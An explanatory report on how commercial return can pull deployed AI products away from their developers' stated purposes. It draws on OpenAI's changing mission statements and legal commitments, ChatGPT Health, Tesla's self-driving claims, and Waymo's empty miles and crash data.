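# How Commercial Return Pulls Deployed AI Away from Its Developers' Stated Purposes

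## What does it mean for an AI system to be pulled away from its stated purpose?

The stated purpose of a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) is what it publicly says the organisation and its products are for. Actual use is what people and firms do with a product once it is on the market. Paying use is the part of actual use that brings in revenue, and it can be a small part, since many chatbots have a free version. Stated purpose and actual use often differ, for many reasons. One is commercial pull, which is a change in use or design that happens only because it earns more.

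The issue arises in at least three industries. Makers of self-driving vehicles sell cars, driver assistance and rides. Developers of general-purpose models sell access through a foundation model API, a paid interface that lets other software send requests to the model. Other firms sell enterprise agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work for a company using its own tools and data. In each industry, there may be an integrator between the developer and the user. An integrator is a company that builds the developer's model or driving system into a product or operation for someone else. The closest legal term is "downstream provider", defined in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, though that term also covers a developer that builds its own model into a product.

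A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. An intent-based safety case includes the premise that people will use the system as its developer intends, so a gap between intended and actual use can undermine the case.

The worry that a project will drift from its purpose is older than AI. American newspapers began to write of "mission creep" in 1993, during the intervention in Somalia, which started as humanitarian relief and led to American soldiers fighting a warlord's forces in Mogadishu. Scholars of technology use a similar term, "function creep", which the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops describes as the gradual expansion of a system's functions beyond its original ones. Koops notes that the word "creep" already implies something wrong, while the literature is vague about what the wrong is. A hospital that finds a good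 new use for a scheduling model, for example, has departed from the developer's stated purpose and may have harmed nobody. According to the AI Now Institute, Koops recommends reassessing a system regularly and, where its function has changed, arguing why the change fits what the system is supposed to do, though "supposed to do" has more than one meaning for a commercial AI product.

### Four levels of purpose

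The mission is what the organisation exists to achieve. The advertised benefit, one level below, is what the marketing promises a buyer. The documented intended use is narrower and covers the specific use and conditions for which a provider documents, sells and tests the system. The last level, permitted uses, covers whatever the terms of service do not prohibit.

OpenAI's health product has all four. Rediff's *OpenAI India Head On How AI Is Moving Beyond Experiments* (2026) restates the company's mission, which is that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most kinds of work) should benefit all humanity. Other developers' missions are about as broad, and almost any lawful product could fit such missions. For example, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind as working "to ensure AI benefits everyone".

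OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) advertises a more specific benefit, a separate space in the chatbot where people can connect their medical records and feel "more informed, prepared, and confident". It also documents the intended use, which is to support medical care, not replace it, and states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* reports the same limit from the company's fine print. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) set out what is permitted. They forbid anyone to build or offer tools that give other people tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, but they do not forbid people to ask about their own symptoms.

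When someone asks ChatGPT what is causing a rash, the question breaks no rule, serves the mission as much as any use does, and may leave the person feeling informed. But it is also a request for a diagnosis, which the documentation excludes. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, from Pew Research Center, reports that 25% of 3,488 US adults surveyed in June 2026 said they use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, though that figure covers every company's chatbots. Gallup found that most Americans who take health advice from AI use it to supplement ordinary care, which is the use OpenAI advertises, but 14% of recent users reported forgoing a visit to a healthcare provider.

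At Tesla the mismatch ran the other way, with advertising that promised more than the product could do. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), a notice from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, Tesla's website from May 2021 described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then and still could not in December 2025. Tesla later renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". A driver who watches the road throughout is using the car as documented and is not getting what the advertisement described. (For driving systems the documentation normally includes an operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work.)

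It can be hard to establish what a company advertised to which customers. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that in October 2026 a US federal appeals court decertified a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims because there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on the website. Any comparison between what a company promised and how its system is used therefore has to specify the statement and its date.

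European law combines two of the levels. The EU AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements". Advertising claims therefore count even if the manual is more cautious. The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

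What a company permits is the weakest guide to its system's purpose, because companies write terms of service with their legal exposure in mind. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, observed that some providers of general-purpose systems were already prohibiting high-risk uses in their policies to reduce what regulators could require of them. CEE Legal Matters describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant and a company does so anyway. The company has then changed the system's intended purpose and may unknowingly have become the legal provider of a high-risk system, so the ban protects Microsoft even when a customer ignores it.

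The uses a developer permits also change over time. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that developers could not build tweet and Instagram generators on its models, but the rules in force since 20 November 2026 contain no such ban. Under these rules, OpenAI can also grant chosen partners exceptions case by case, so the published rules don't show everything it permits.

### Four kinds of departure

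Suppose a company promises an AI tutor that will teach schoolchildren mathematics, reading and science. The tutor's use can differ from this purpose in four ways.

An AI tutor meant to teach schoolchildren can be pulled away from that purpose in four ways. In replacement, the schools drop out and the tutor ends up training insurance staff. In narrowing, children still use it, but only for mathematics and only before exams. In spread, the lessons continue as promised while parents start to use the tutor as a companion for a lonely child. In postponement, the company sells teachers a marking tool first and says the tutor will follow.

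Health questions on ChatGPT are a case of spread, while Tesla is a case of postponement, since the company sold a supervised system while the unsupervised one remained a promise. An observer who counts only the new use can mistake spread for replacement, but checking whether the old use shrank distinguishes the two. Postponement is even harder to tell from replacement because it depends on what happens later. If the promised product has no date, or a date that keeps moving, buyers in practice have a replacement, even though the company can truthfully say that it has abandoned nothing.

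Narrowing depends more than the others on what the observer counts.

### Customers, tokens and dollars

A system's use mix is the share of its total use that each kind of use makes up. A developer might have 1,000 customers, of whom 900 pay nothing, 90 pay $20 a month each, and 10 are firms that each pay $5,000 a month to have the model write code.

| Group | Customers | Revenue per month | Share of customers | Share of revenue |
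|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free users | 900 | $0 | 90% | 0% |
| Subscribers | 90 | $1,800 | 9% | 3.5% |
| Coding firms | 10 | $50,000 | 1% | 96.5% |

If this developer promised a helpful assistant for everyone, it has kept that promise as measured by its number of customers, though its revenue is that of a coding business. Both figures are correct, but a headline that gives only one will mislead.

Other measures give different results. If each of the ten firms has 100 programmers using the model, coders make up about half of all its users. The industry also counts tokens, the units of text by which developers usually bill, each about three quarters of an English word. Token counts give most weight to heavy users, such as software that sends requests all day. Dollar figures can also mislead, because companies often publish run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. The month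 in the table would give a run-rate of $621,600 even if half the coding firms cancelled the next day.

The table also shows where pull could come from. Losing a single coding firm would cost the developer $5,000 a month, while losing every subscriber would cost $1,800, so a manager deciding which complaint to fix first has an obvious reason to favour the firm. But the table does not show that anything has changed for anyone else. The subscribers' share of revenue fell from 100% to 3.5% when the ten firms arrived, but they may have been asking the same questions throughout.

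### How to tell whether revenue was the cause

Economists have studied this problem in microfinance, the business of making small loans to people whom banks do not serve. Many microlenders say their mission is to reduce poverty. As they grew, their average loan often grew too, which looked like a turn towards richer clients. *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011) separates three explanations that cannot be told apart by average loan size alone. Borrowers who repay reliably may qualify for larger loans. The lender may take on richer clients to pay for more loans to poor ones, which is cross-subsidy (an AI developer can say the same of coding revenue that funds its research). Or richer clients may crowd out poor ones, and the paper calls only this mission drift.

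The average loan can rise in both of the last two cases. Suppose a lender with 100 poor clients who borrow $100 each adds 20 richer ones who borrow $1,000 each. If the profit pays for 50 more poor clients, the average loan rises from $100 to about $206. If the lender instead drops 50 poor clients, it rises to about $357. We can tell which happened only by counting the poor clients.

This helps explain why the evidence on microfinance conflicts. *Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009), which used 2007 data on 600 lenders in 84 countries, found signs of drift among those that commercialised quickly. MicroCapital summarises another study that, like the first, relied on loan size. It found no drift overall, partly because average loans had shrunk by 2.2% between 1999 and 2007.

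Three kinds of evidence would help show whether revenue caused an AI system to depart from its stated purpose. The first is timing, since the change should come after the revenue or a clear prospect of it. Timing is the easiest evidence to get, but it seldom settles the question alone. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla ended Autopilot, its older driver-assistance product, and moved Full Self-Driving to a $99-a-month subscription as a regulator's deadline approached. The timing fits commercial pull, because a subscription brings in steady income, but it also fits the regulator's threat. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences by dropping the word "Autopilot" from its California marketing. The order explains the change of name, but it did not require Tesla to change how it charged customers.

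Internal documents such as board papers, emails and pricing models are better evidence because they can show what the decision-makers expected to earn and which alternatives they rejected. But a memo that mentions revenue does not prove that the company would have chosen differently if revenue had not been at stake.

That leaves comparison with developers that have other sources of money, such as grants or a state budget. If they made the same change, revenue is probably not the explanation. But it is hard to find developers that differ in little else. Armendáriz and Szafarz report, for example, that among the ten largest microlenders, the four with poverty reduction as their main mission made loans averaging about $175 in 2007, against $1,065 for the other six. This sixfold gap overstates the difference in commitment to the poor, because all four were in Asia and three of the six were in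 richer Latin American countries. Measured against income per head, with figures for 2006, the gap was about 25% to 35%. A university laboratory with no coding customers would be an equally poor comparison for OpenAI if the laboratory's model could not write good code.

Each rival explanation leaves different evidence. One is that a capability arrived later than expected, so a developer that didn't need revenue would have missed the date too. This explains much of Tesla's delay, but not the wording of its advertisements. Another is that a capability arrived early, when a model turned out to be good at something nobody had planned to sell.

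A system may also take on a new use because users want it. More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health when OpenAI announced its health product, so the spread into health began with users. The company made users on the free plan eligible for early access along with subscribers. It may still have designed the product because it expected to earn money from it, but the usage figures cannot show whether it did.

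A sincere change of view is the hardest alternative to commercial pressure to rule out as an explanation. It is most believable where the change cost the developer money. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a paper on why organisations abandon AI projects, cites the payments company Klarna's retreat from its "AI-first" policy as a case of "changing priorities or incentives". That phrase does not separate a change of mind from a change in what is profitable, as we need to do here.

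Sometimes an AI system moves away from its stated purpose without anyone deciding that it should. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) draws on information systems research that uses "drift" to mean the unexpected results of people and systems acting on each other, and that does not attribute drift to any single decision. In such cases there would be no memo ordering the change, although money might still have influenced each of many small choices.

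Claims about commercial pull often don't show that it changed a decision. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that Amazon's investment in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, created expectations of return that "will increasingly compete with mission priorities over time". This is a plausible forecast of pressure. Showing that the pressure had an effect would require identifying a decision Anthropic made, establishing that the expectation of return preceded it, and giving a reason to think the company would have decided otherwise with different funding.

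## What purposes have AI developers stated, and which can be tested?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and American nonprofits must describe their mission every year in a public tax filing. OpenAI's filings therefore provide a year-by-year record of its stated purpose.

The earliest statements were fairly specific. In its 2016 application for tax-exempt status, OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also said it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit firms and intended to make its research freely available. Its mission at the time was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial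 return".

Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the mission lines in the filings for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Change in the mission line |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version, with a promise to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018 | The promise to share openly disappears |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself; before, it wanted to help the world build it |
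| 2022 | AI that "benefits humanity" becomes AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence replaces everything: to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity |

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) counts six changes but lists six wordings, which makes five changes. Gioino also wrote that every filing before the latest contained the word "safely". OpenAI added that word only in 2022, though all of those filings mentioned safe AI.

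OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed its latest filing, *Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, on 17 November 2025. About three weeks earlier, the company had finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Alnoor Ebrahim, the scholar of nonprofit accountability who first noticed the new wording, argued that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety. The timing is consistent with that argument. Gioino notes that $6.6 billion of investment from 2024 would have become debt if OpenAI had not restructured.

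But the wording already appeared in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which gave the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes the restructuring, quotes the same words from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation. Elsewhere in the 2024 filing, OpenAI still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity". The company seems to have brought its tax form into line with language it had used for seven years, so the edit is weak evidence of a change in priorities.

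Gioino quotes OpenAI's reply that the "words and approach changed to serve the same goal". OpenAI (2024) wrote this eleven months before Altman signed the filing, to explain a rewording from 2019, so it is not a direct answer to Ebrahim. But it is the company's general position. A spokesperson told the Associated Press much the same about the 2016 application, saying that the mission had stayed constant and the way of pursuing it had evolved.

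OpenAI's promise to stay out of commercial products is more revealing than the word "safely". In March 2019, when it created an arm that could take investors' money, OpenAI (2019) still planned to focus on "new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. By 2020 it had changed course. OpenAI explained in 2024 that it had to show its technology could generate revenue in order to raise more capital, "So we built our first product."

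This is unusually direct evidence of commercial pull, because OpenAI names money as the reason. But OpenAI wrote this while arguing for a structure that would attract more investment, so it had a motive to present the need for capital as unavoidable. It also says that the product taught it about safety in the real world and began to deliver the benefits it had promised. The nonprofit's filings kept the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" through 2023. That may have been true of the nonprofit, since a separate company sold the products.

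The promises that developers dropped over these years were the ones that events could contradict. Once a company sells products, it can no longer say that it has no plans to, but it can still say that it works for the benefit of humanity. An unchanged mission is therefore weak evidence that the company itself hasn't changed.

### Which statements bind anyone?

Most statements of purpose appear in blog posts, interviews and slogans, and nobody can enforce them. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 share prospectus, but the words were not legally binding, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out. Advertising is a partial exception, because a regulator can act against false claims, as California did with Tesla.

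Willison notes that the IRS can use the mission statement in a nonprofit's tax filing to judge whether it still deserves its tax exemption. But the 2016 application did not commit OpenAI to its original plans. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that an organisation whose plans change must report this on its annual returns, and that OpenAI had done so.

A corporate charter loosely binds a company's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially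 affects. According to Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, the certificate of incorporation for OpenAI's business similarly names the OpenAI mission as its public benefit.

The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) allows only shareholders to sue over that balance, so customers and members of the public who own no shares cannot. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so the $2 million minimum would apply. Under the Code's rules on directors' personal liability, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

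The law is more helpful to directors who want to put the mission first. Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC in change of control* (2026) reports the first written Delaware decision on what directors of a public benefit corporation owe shareholders when control of the company changes hands. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. The court held that the directors did not have "Revlon duties", the usual obligation to get shareholders the best price in a sale. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gave ABC News the contrasting example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, an ordinary company whose directors would have had a duty to accept such a high offer even if they distrusted Musk.

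A charter also leaves open how a company pursues its purpose. In an example from Practical Law (2020), a company that exists to provide nutritious meals can change how it provides them without amending its charter. By the same logic, an AI developer whose purpose is to benefit humanity could move from research to chatbots to office software under the same charter.

The most specific obligations come from a contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). In it, OpenAI agreed that its business would have the same mission as the nonprofit and that the business's board would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security matters. The business must report publicly on its progress at least once a year, and the nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the business's mission. Disputes go to a San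 Francisco court. OpenAI must also publish its Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the business will use to carry out the mission, but there is no stated penalty for breaking those principles.

### What would contradict "benefit humanity"?

One way to test a stated purpose is to ask which uses would contradict it. If a company promises to reduce traffic, a system that puts more cars on the road would contradict that promise. Almost no lawful product would contradict "benefits all of humanity", because nearly everything people pay for benefits somebody.

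Developers can also count revenue as a benefit. OpenAI argued in 2024 that the success of its business would leave the nonprofit better funded and better able to pursue the mission. On that reasoning, a product with no social value of its own would still serve the mission if it made money. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, published when the company completed its restructuring, says the new structure ensures that mission and commercial success "advance together". If a developer treats all income as progress towards its mission, no use that brings in income can count as a departure from that mission.

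Companies with almost identical missions have also reached opposite conclusions about the same use. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because the company wanted to restrict uses such as mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Google then agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". Google's AI laboratory says it works to ensure AI benefits everyone, and Anthropic's stated purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity. An observer could not have predicted from these statements which company would refuse.

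Some commitments around these missions are narrower. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power", which would count against, say, selling its best model to a single government. It also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. An outsider could check whether OpenAI stopped competing, but OpenAI decides whether the rival shares its values and how close it is to AGI. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm in its first yearly report, then due soon, that it still stands by this promise to assist a rival.

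OpenAI's more recent aims are about access. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, gave the goal of putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* promises everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". We can count how many people have access to a system, but agreeing on whether it is an AGI is harder. The count also doesn't measure what people do with the system, which OpenAI says they may use however they choose.

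Anthropic's pledge of at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, reported by ABC News, is easier to measure. But the pledge concerns where the company's wealth goes, so Anthropic could keep it whatever its customers did with its models.

### What Google promised from self-driving cars

When Google announced the self-driving car project that became the robotaxi company Waymo, it named goals that others could measure. *What we're driving at* (Google, 2010) says the company wanted to prevent accidents, free up people's time and reduce carbon emissions by changing how people use cars. *Would you let Google drive you to work?* (Weintraub, 2010) quotes the details. Google believed the technology could cut the 1.2 million annual road deaths "perhaps by as much as half". It was confident that self-driving cars would transform car sharing and so significantly reduce car use, and it expected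 "highway trains" of cars to save energy.

Google made these claims before it had a way to earn money from the cars. Weintraub could only guess at possible ways, such as advertising restaurants along the route or selling more web searches to passengers with free hands. This makes the claims a useful baseline for the later business. They are also heavily hedged with "potential" and "perhaps" and give no date or place, so Google could miss all of them for decades without strictly breaking its word. We can check whether each quantity moves in the promised direction, but the result depends on what we measure.

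Reducing road deaths is the clearest example of a stated purpose that can be tested. Google co-founder Sergey Brin stressed it to shareholders five years later, writing that more than a million road deaths a year made self-driving cars "a risk worth taking" (Fortune, 2015). The simplest measure is deaths per mile compared with human drivers on similar roads. But Google's claim was about total deaths, which also depend on how far people travel. If self-driving cars halved deaths per mile but cheap rides led people to travel twice as far, as many people would die as before.

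Car use can rise even as car sharing spreads. Someone who drives 10 miles to work adds 10 miles of traffic. If a robotaxi first travels 3 miles empty to collect the same person, the trip adds 13 miles. A fair count of traffic, energy use or carbon emissions has to include these empty miles and the robotaxi trips that people would otherwise have made by bus or on foot.

Google supported its claim about saving time with a US government figure of 52 minutes' commuting per working day, or a little over 200 hours a year. A commuter gets those hours back only if nobody in the car has to watch the road, so a supervised system like Tesla's does not free them. Someone who could already read on the train gains little by switching. The claim has no obvious meaning for a freight truck with nobody aboard, though the claims about accidents and energy still apply.

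### What "assists workers" would mean

Companies that sell AI for the workplace often present it as help for employees. Microsoft's name for its assistant, Copilot, implies that a person remains in control. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* takes its title from OpenAI's account of its plans in 2026. Read literally, that sentence would allow a company to automate 95% of all work. It is also in tension with OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The two are compatible only if people keep doing work that machines could do better, or if enough work remains that machines could not do better.

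We can test the stronger claim, that agents assist workers, but not with the developer's data alone. Suppose ten people answer 1,000 customer questions a day, and an agent takes over 600 of the questions. The employer could keep all ten people and give them more time for difficult cases, or keep only the four needed to answer the remaining 400 at the old pace. The agent's logs would look the same either way, so we would need the employer's staffing records to tell assistance from replacement.

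| Claim | Developer and date | Legal force | What would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role in commercial products; research freely available | OpenAI, 2016 (reported by ABC News) | Must report changes to the IRS | Product launches; share of research published |
| Will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI, and assist it | OpenAI, 2018 | Must publish the Charter under its contract with California | Whether OpenAI stops when a rival qualifies |
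| A personal AGI for everyone on Earth | OpenAI, 2026 | None | Share of the world's people with access |
| Road deaths cut by up to half | Google, 2010 (quoted by Weintraub) | None | Deaths per mile and in total |
| Significantly less car use | Google, 2010 (quoted by Weintraub) | None | Total vehicle miles, including empty ones |
| Lower carbon emissions | Google, 2010 | None | Emissions per passenger-mile and in total |
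| Time freed for travellers | Google, 2010 | None | Hours in which a former driver need not watch the road |
| Not "entirely automating everything" | OpenAI, 2026 (reported by TechRadar) | None | Share of tasks people still do; employers' staffing records |

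## Do self-driving vehicles earn their money where their makers promised the benefits?

Google had no way to earn money from self-driving cars when it listed their benefits in 2010. Waymo now sells rides in several American cities, so we can compare those promises with the service people pay for. Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers, but they drive nearly half of their California miles empty.

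### Traffic

Google promised significantly less car use. The best public evidence comes from California, whose Public Utilities Commission requires quarterly reports from robotaxi companies. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyses Waymo's reports from August 2023, when the company began full-time paid service in San Francisco, to December 2025. Over those 29 months, Waymo completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles.

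The reports divide these miles into three periods. In period 1, a car is waiting for a booking or moving to a better place to wait. In period 2, it is driving to pick up a rider. Period 3 runs from pick-up to drop-off. Abdelhalim found that cars carried a passenger for only about 54% of the miles. The average trip took about 6.3 miles of driving, 2.9 of them empty.

The passenger share was 36% in the first month, rose as the service grew, and levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025. Cars drove fewer miles to reach their riders, probably because a larger fleet more often has a car nearby, but the miles driven without a booking rose and fell with no clear trend. Passenger trips became longer in the second half of 2025, as Waymo expanded into suburbs and onto freeways, but this barely raised the share.

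A ride-hailing fleet has to drive some miles empty because people do not travel evenly in both directions. Suppose ten commuters each take a robotaxi from a suburb to the city centre at 8 a.m., and only four people want to go the other way. Six cars must drive back empty or sit in the centre, where they may earn little until the evening. Riders also expect a car within minutes, so the company has to keep spare cars close to likely customers. It could cut empty miles by making riders wait longer, which would lose customers, or by renting more parking, which would cost money.

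If Waymo had rejected such a change because it would earn less, that would be commercial pull, but the filings contain no evidence either way. Abdelhalim cites an earlier estimate that conventional ride-hailing services such as Uber and Lyft drive more than 40% of their miles without a paying passenger, which is close to Waymo's recent 43–45%. So the empty miles seem to come with ride-hailing, with or without a human driver.

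Shared rides do little to offset the empty miles. The average trip carried about 1.4 passengers throughout the period, which Abdelhalim takes as a sign that few people want to share.

The effect on traffic depends on how riders would otherwise have travelled, which the filings cannot show. The vehicles have a passenger on board for 56% of their miles, so each mile a rider travels takes about 1.8 miles of driving. The table compares this with the alternatives, assuming a human-driven ride-hailing car is empty for 40% of its miles.

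| What the rider would otherwise have done | Miles of driving without the robotaxi | Miles of driving with it | Added traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven their own car | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Hailed a car with a human driver | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Walked, taken a bus or stayed at home | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

These figures leave out the miles that drivers spend looking for parking, and they are based on the assumption that the bus runs with or without the rider. The robotaxi adds traffic in every row. Google's promise would hold only if robotaxis changed more than the single trip, for example if they led a household to sell a car and then travel less. Surveys of riders could show whether this happens. The public filings give only totals for trips, passengers and miles, because the companies claim that much of the rest is confidential.

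Extra miles also make it harder to keep Google's promise of lower carbon emissions. A robotaxi that drives 1.8 miles for every mile a private car would have driven must emit less than about 56% as much per mile to reduce emissions. Waymo's electric cars may well do so when they replace petrol cars, but they cannot when they replace walking. Waymo does give riders who would otherwise have driven the promised free time, since they don't have to watch the road.

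### Crashes

Google hoped that self-driving cars would cut road deaths by as much as half. It is too early to measure deaths, but several studies have compared crashes, and they all favour Waymo.

It is difficult to compare self-driving cars fairly with human drivers because people leave about half of all crashes unreported, while self-driving companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage until the rules changed in 2025. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tried to correct for this difference. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which a car's automation was switched on, and kept the roughly 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's rate per mile was 68% lower than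 that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that San Francisco's smaller gap may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. This problem weakens the whole method, because if the researchers discarded Waymo crashes that human drivers would have reported, Waymo's real advantage is smaller.

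Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It compares Waymo with human drivers on eleven types of crash, matching them by location, road type and vehicle type. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and no type of crash was significantly more frequent.

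Waymo (2026) has since published figures for more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The 82% is close to the 81% that IIHS found independently on far fewer miles.

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on a researcher's reading of crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% less frequent than for human drivers, and injury claims 92% less frequent. Waymo's cars are newer than most, which could explain some of the gap, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% when the study compared them only with recent models that have modern driver assistance. These are liability claims,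 so they mostly leave out crashes in which somebody else hit the Waymo. This may be why they show a larger gap than the IIHS study, which counted crashes regardless of fault.

None of this yet tests Google's claim about deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at around 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had three or four fatal crashes over the 270 million miles Waymo had reached by September 2026. Those numbers are too small to show that deaths have halved. Waymo's mileage is also less than 0.01 per cent of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year, so even a perfect record would hardly have changed the national figures.

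Empty miles also affect crash rates, most of which count every mile driven. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that 31 of the 64 driverless crashes happened with nobody in the Waymo. If passengers were on board for 54% of the miles in all four cities, as they were in California, Waymo's crash rate per mile with passengers on board was about 40% below the human rate, instead of 68%. For injury crashes, the reduction would be about 65% instead of 81%. The lower figures apply to a rider who would otherwise have driven. The published figures are more accurate for someone who would have hailed a human-driven car, which also has empty miles.

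Even on the less favourable count, paid use appears to serve the promise of fewer crashes. The cars that crash less are the same ones passengers pay to ride in, and Waymo has a commercial reason to keep crashes rare because regulators can stop the service. But the business is growing faster than the evidence about its safety. Waymo now also sells rides on freeways, while the human benchmarks on its safety page are for surface streets.

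Other companies' safety records are harder to judge because companies must report crashes but not mileage. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. This method can include every company, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes more or less often than human drivers do.

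### Kodiak's trucks

Kodiak, founded in 2018, develops a driving system for heavy trucks, and long-haul freight is its oldest business. In January 2024, Axios' *Driverless 18-wheelers coming to Dallas* (2024) reported that the company would open its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston, in the second half of that year. By December, Kodiak had driverless trucks working for a paying customer, but they were carrying sand in an oilfield.

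The customer was Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies the sand that oil companies use in fracking to hold open cracks in the rock. JPT's *Robo trucks ready to begin sand hauling in the Permian Basin* described the original deal, in which Kodiak would convert two of Atlas's trucks to work on private leases in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico.

The operation has become more complex since then. In an interview for FleetOwner's *40,000 driverless hours and counting*, Kodiak's chief operating officer, Michael Wiesinger, said that a 42-mile conveyor belt brings sand to two loading sites, where the trucks collect it. The trucks hauled 300,000 tons in the second quarter of 2026 and had run more than 20 routes without a driver by the end of June. Wiesinger said that the basin has private, county and state roads, some paved and some clay, and that Atlas wants to use the trucks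 throughout it.

Sand hauling is an attractive first market because of how Kodiak charges. Customers own the trucks and pay Kodiak a recurring fee by the mile or by the vehicle, much as they would pay a driver, according to AllMind's *Q3 2025 Kodiak AI Inc Earnings Call*. A truck that doesn't stop for a driver to rest is worth most where there is work day and night, and Atlas runs its driverless trucks around the clock. Short, repeated routes are presumably also easier to test than hundreds of miles of interstate.

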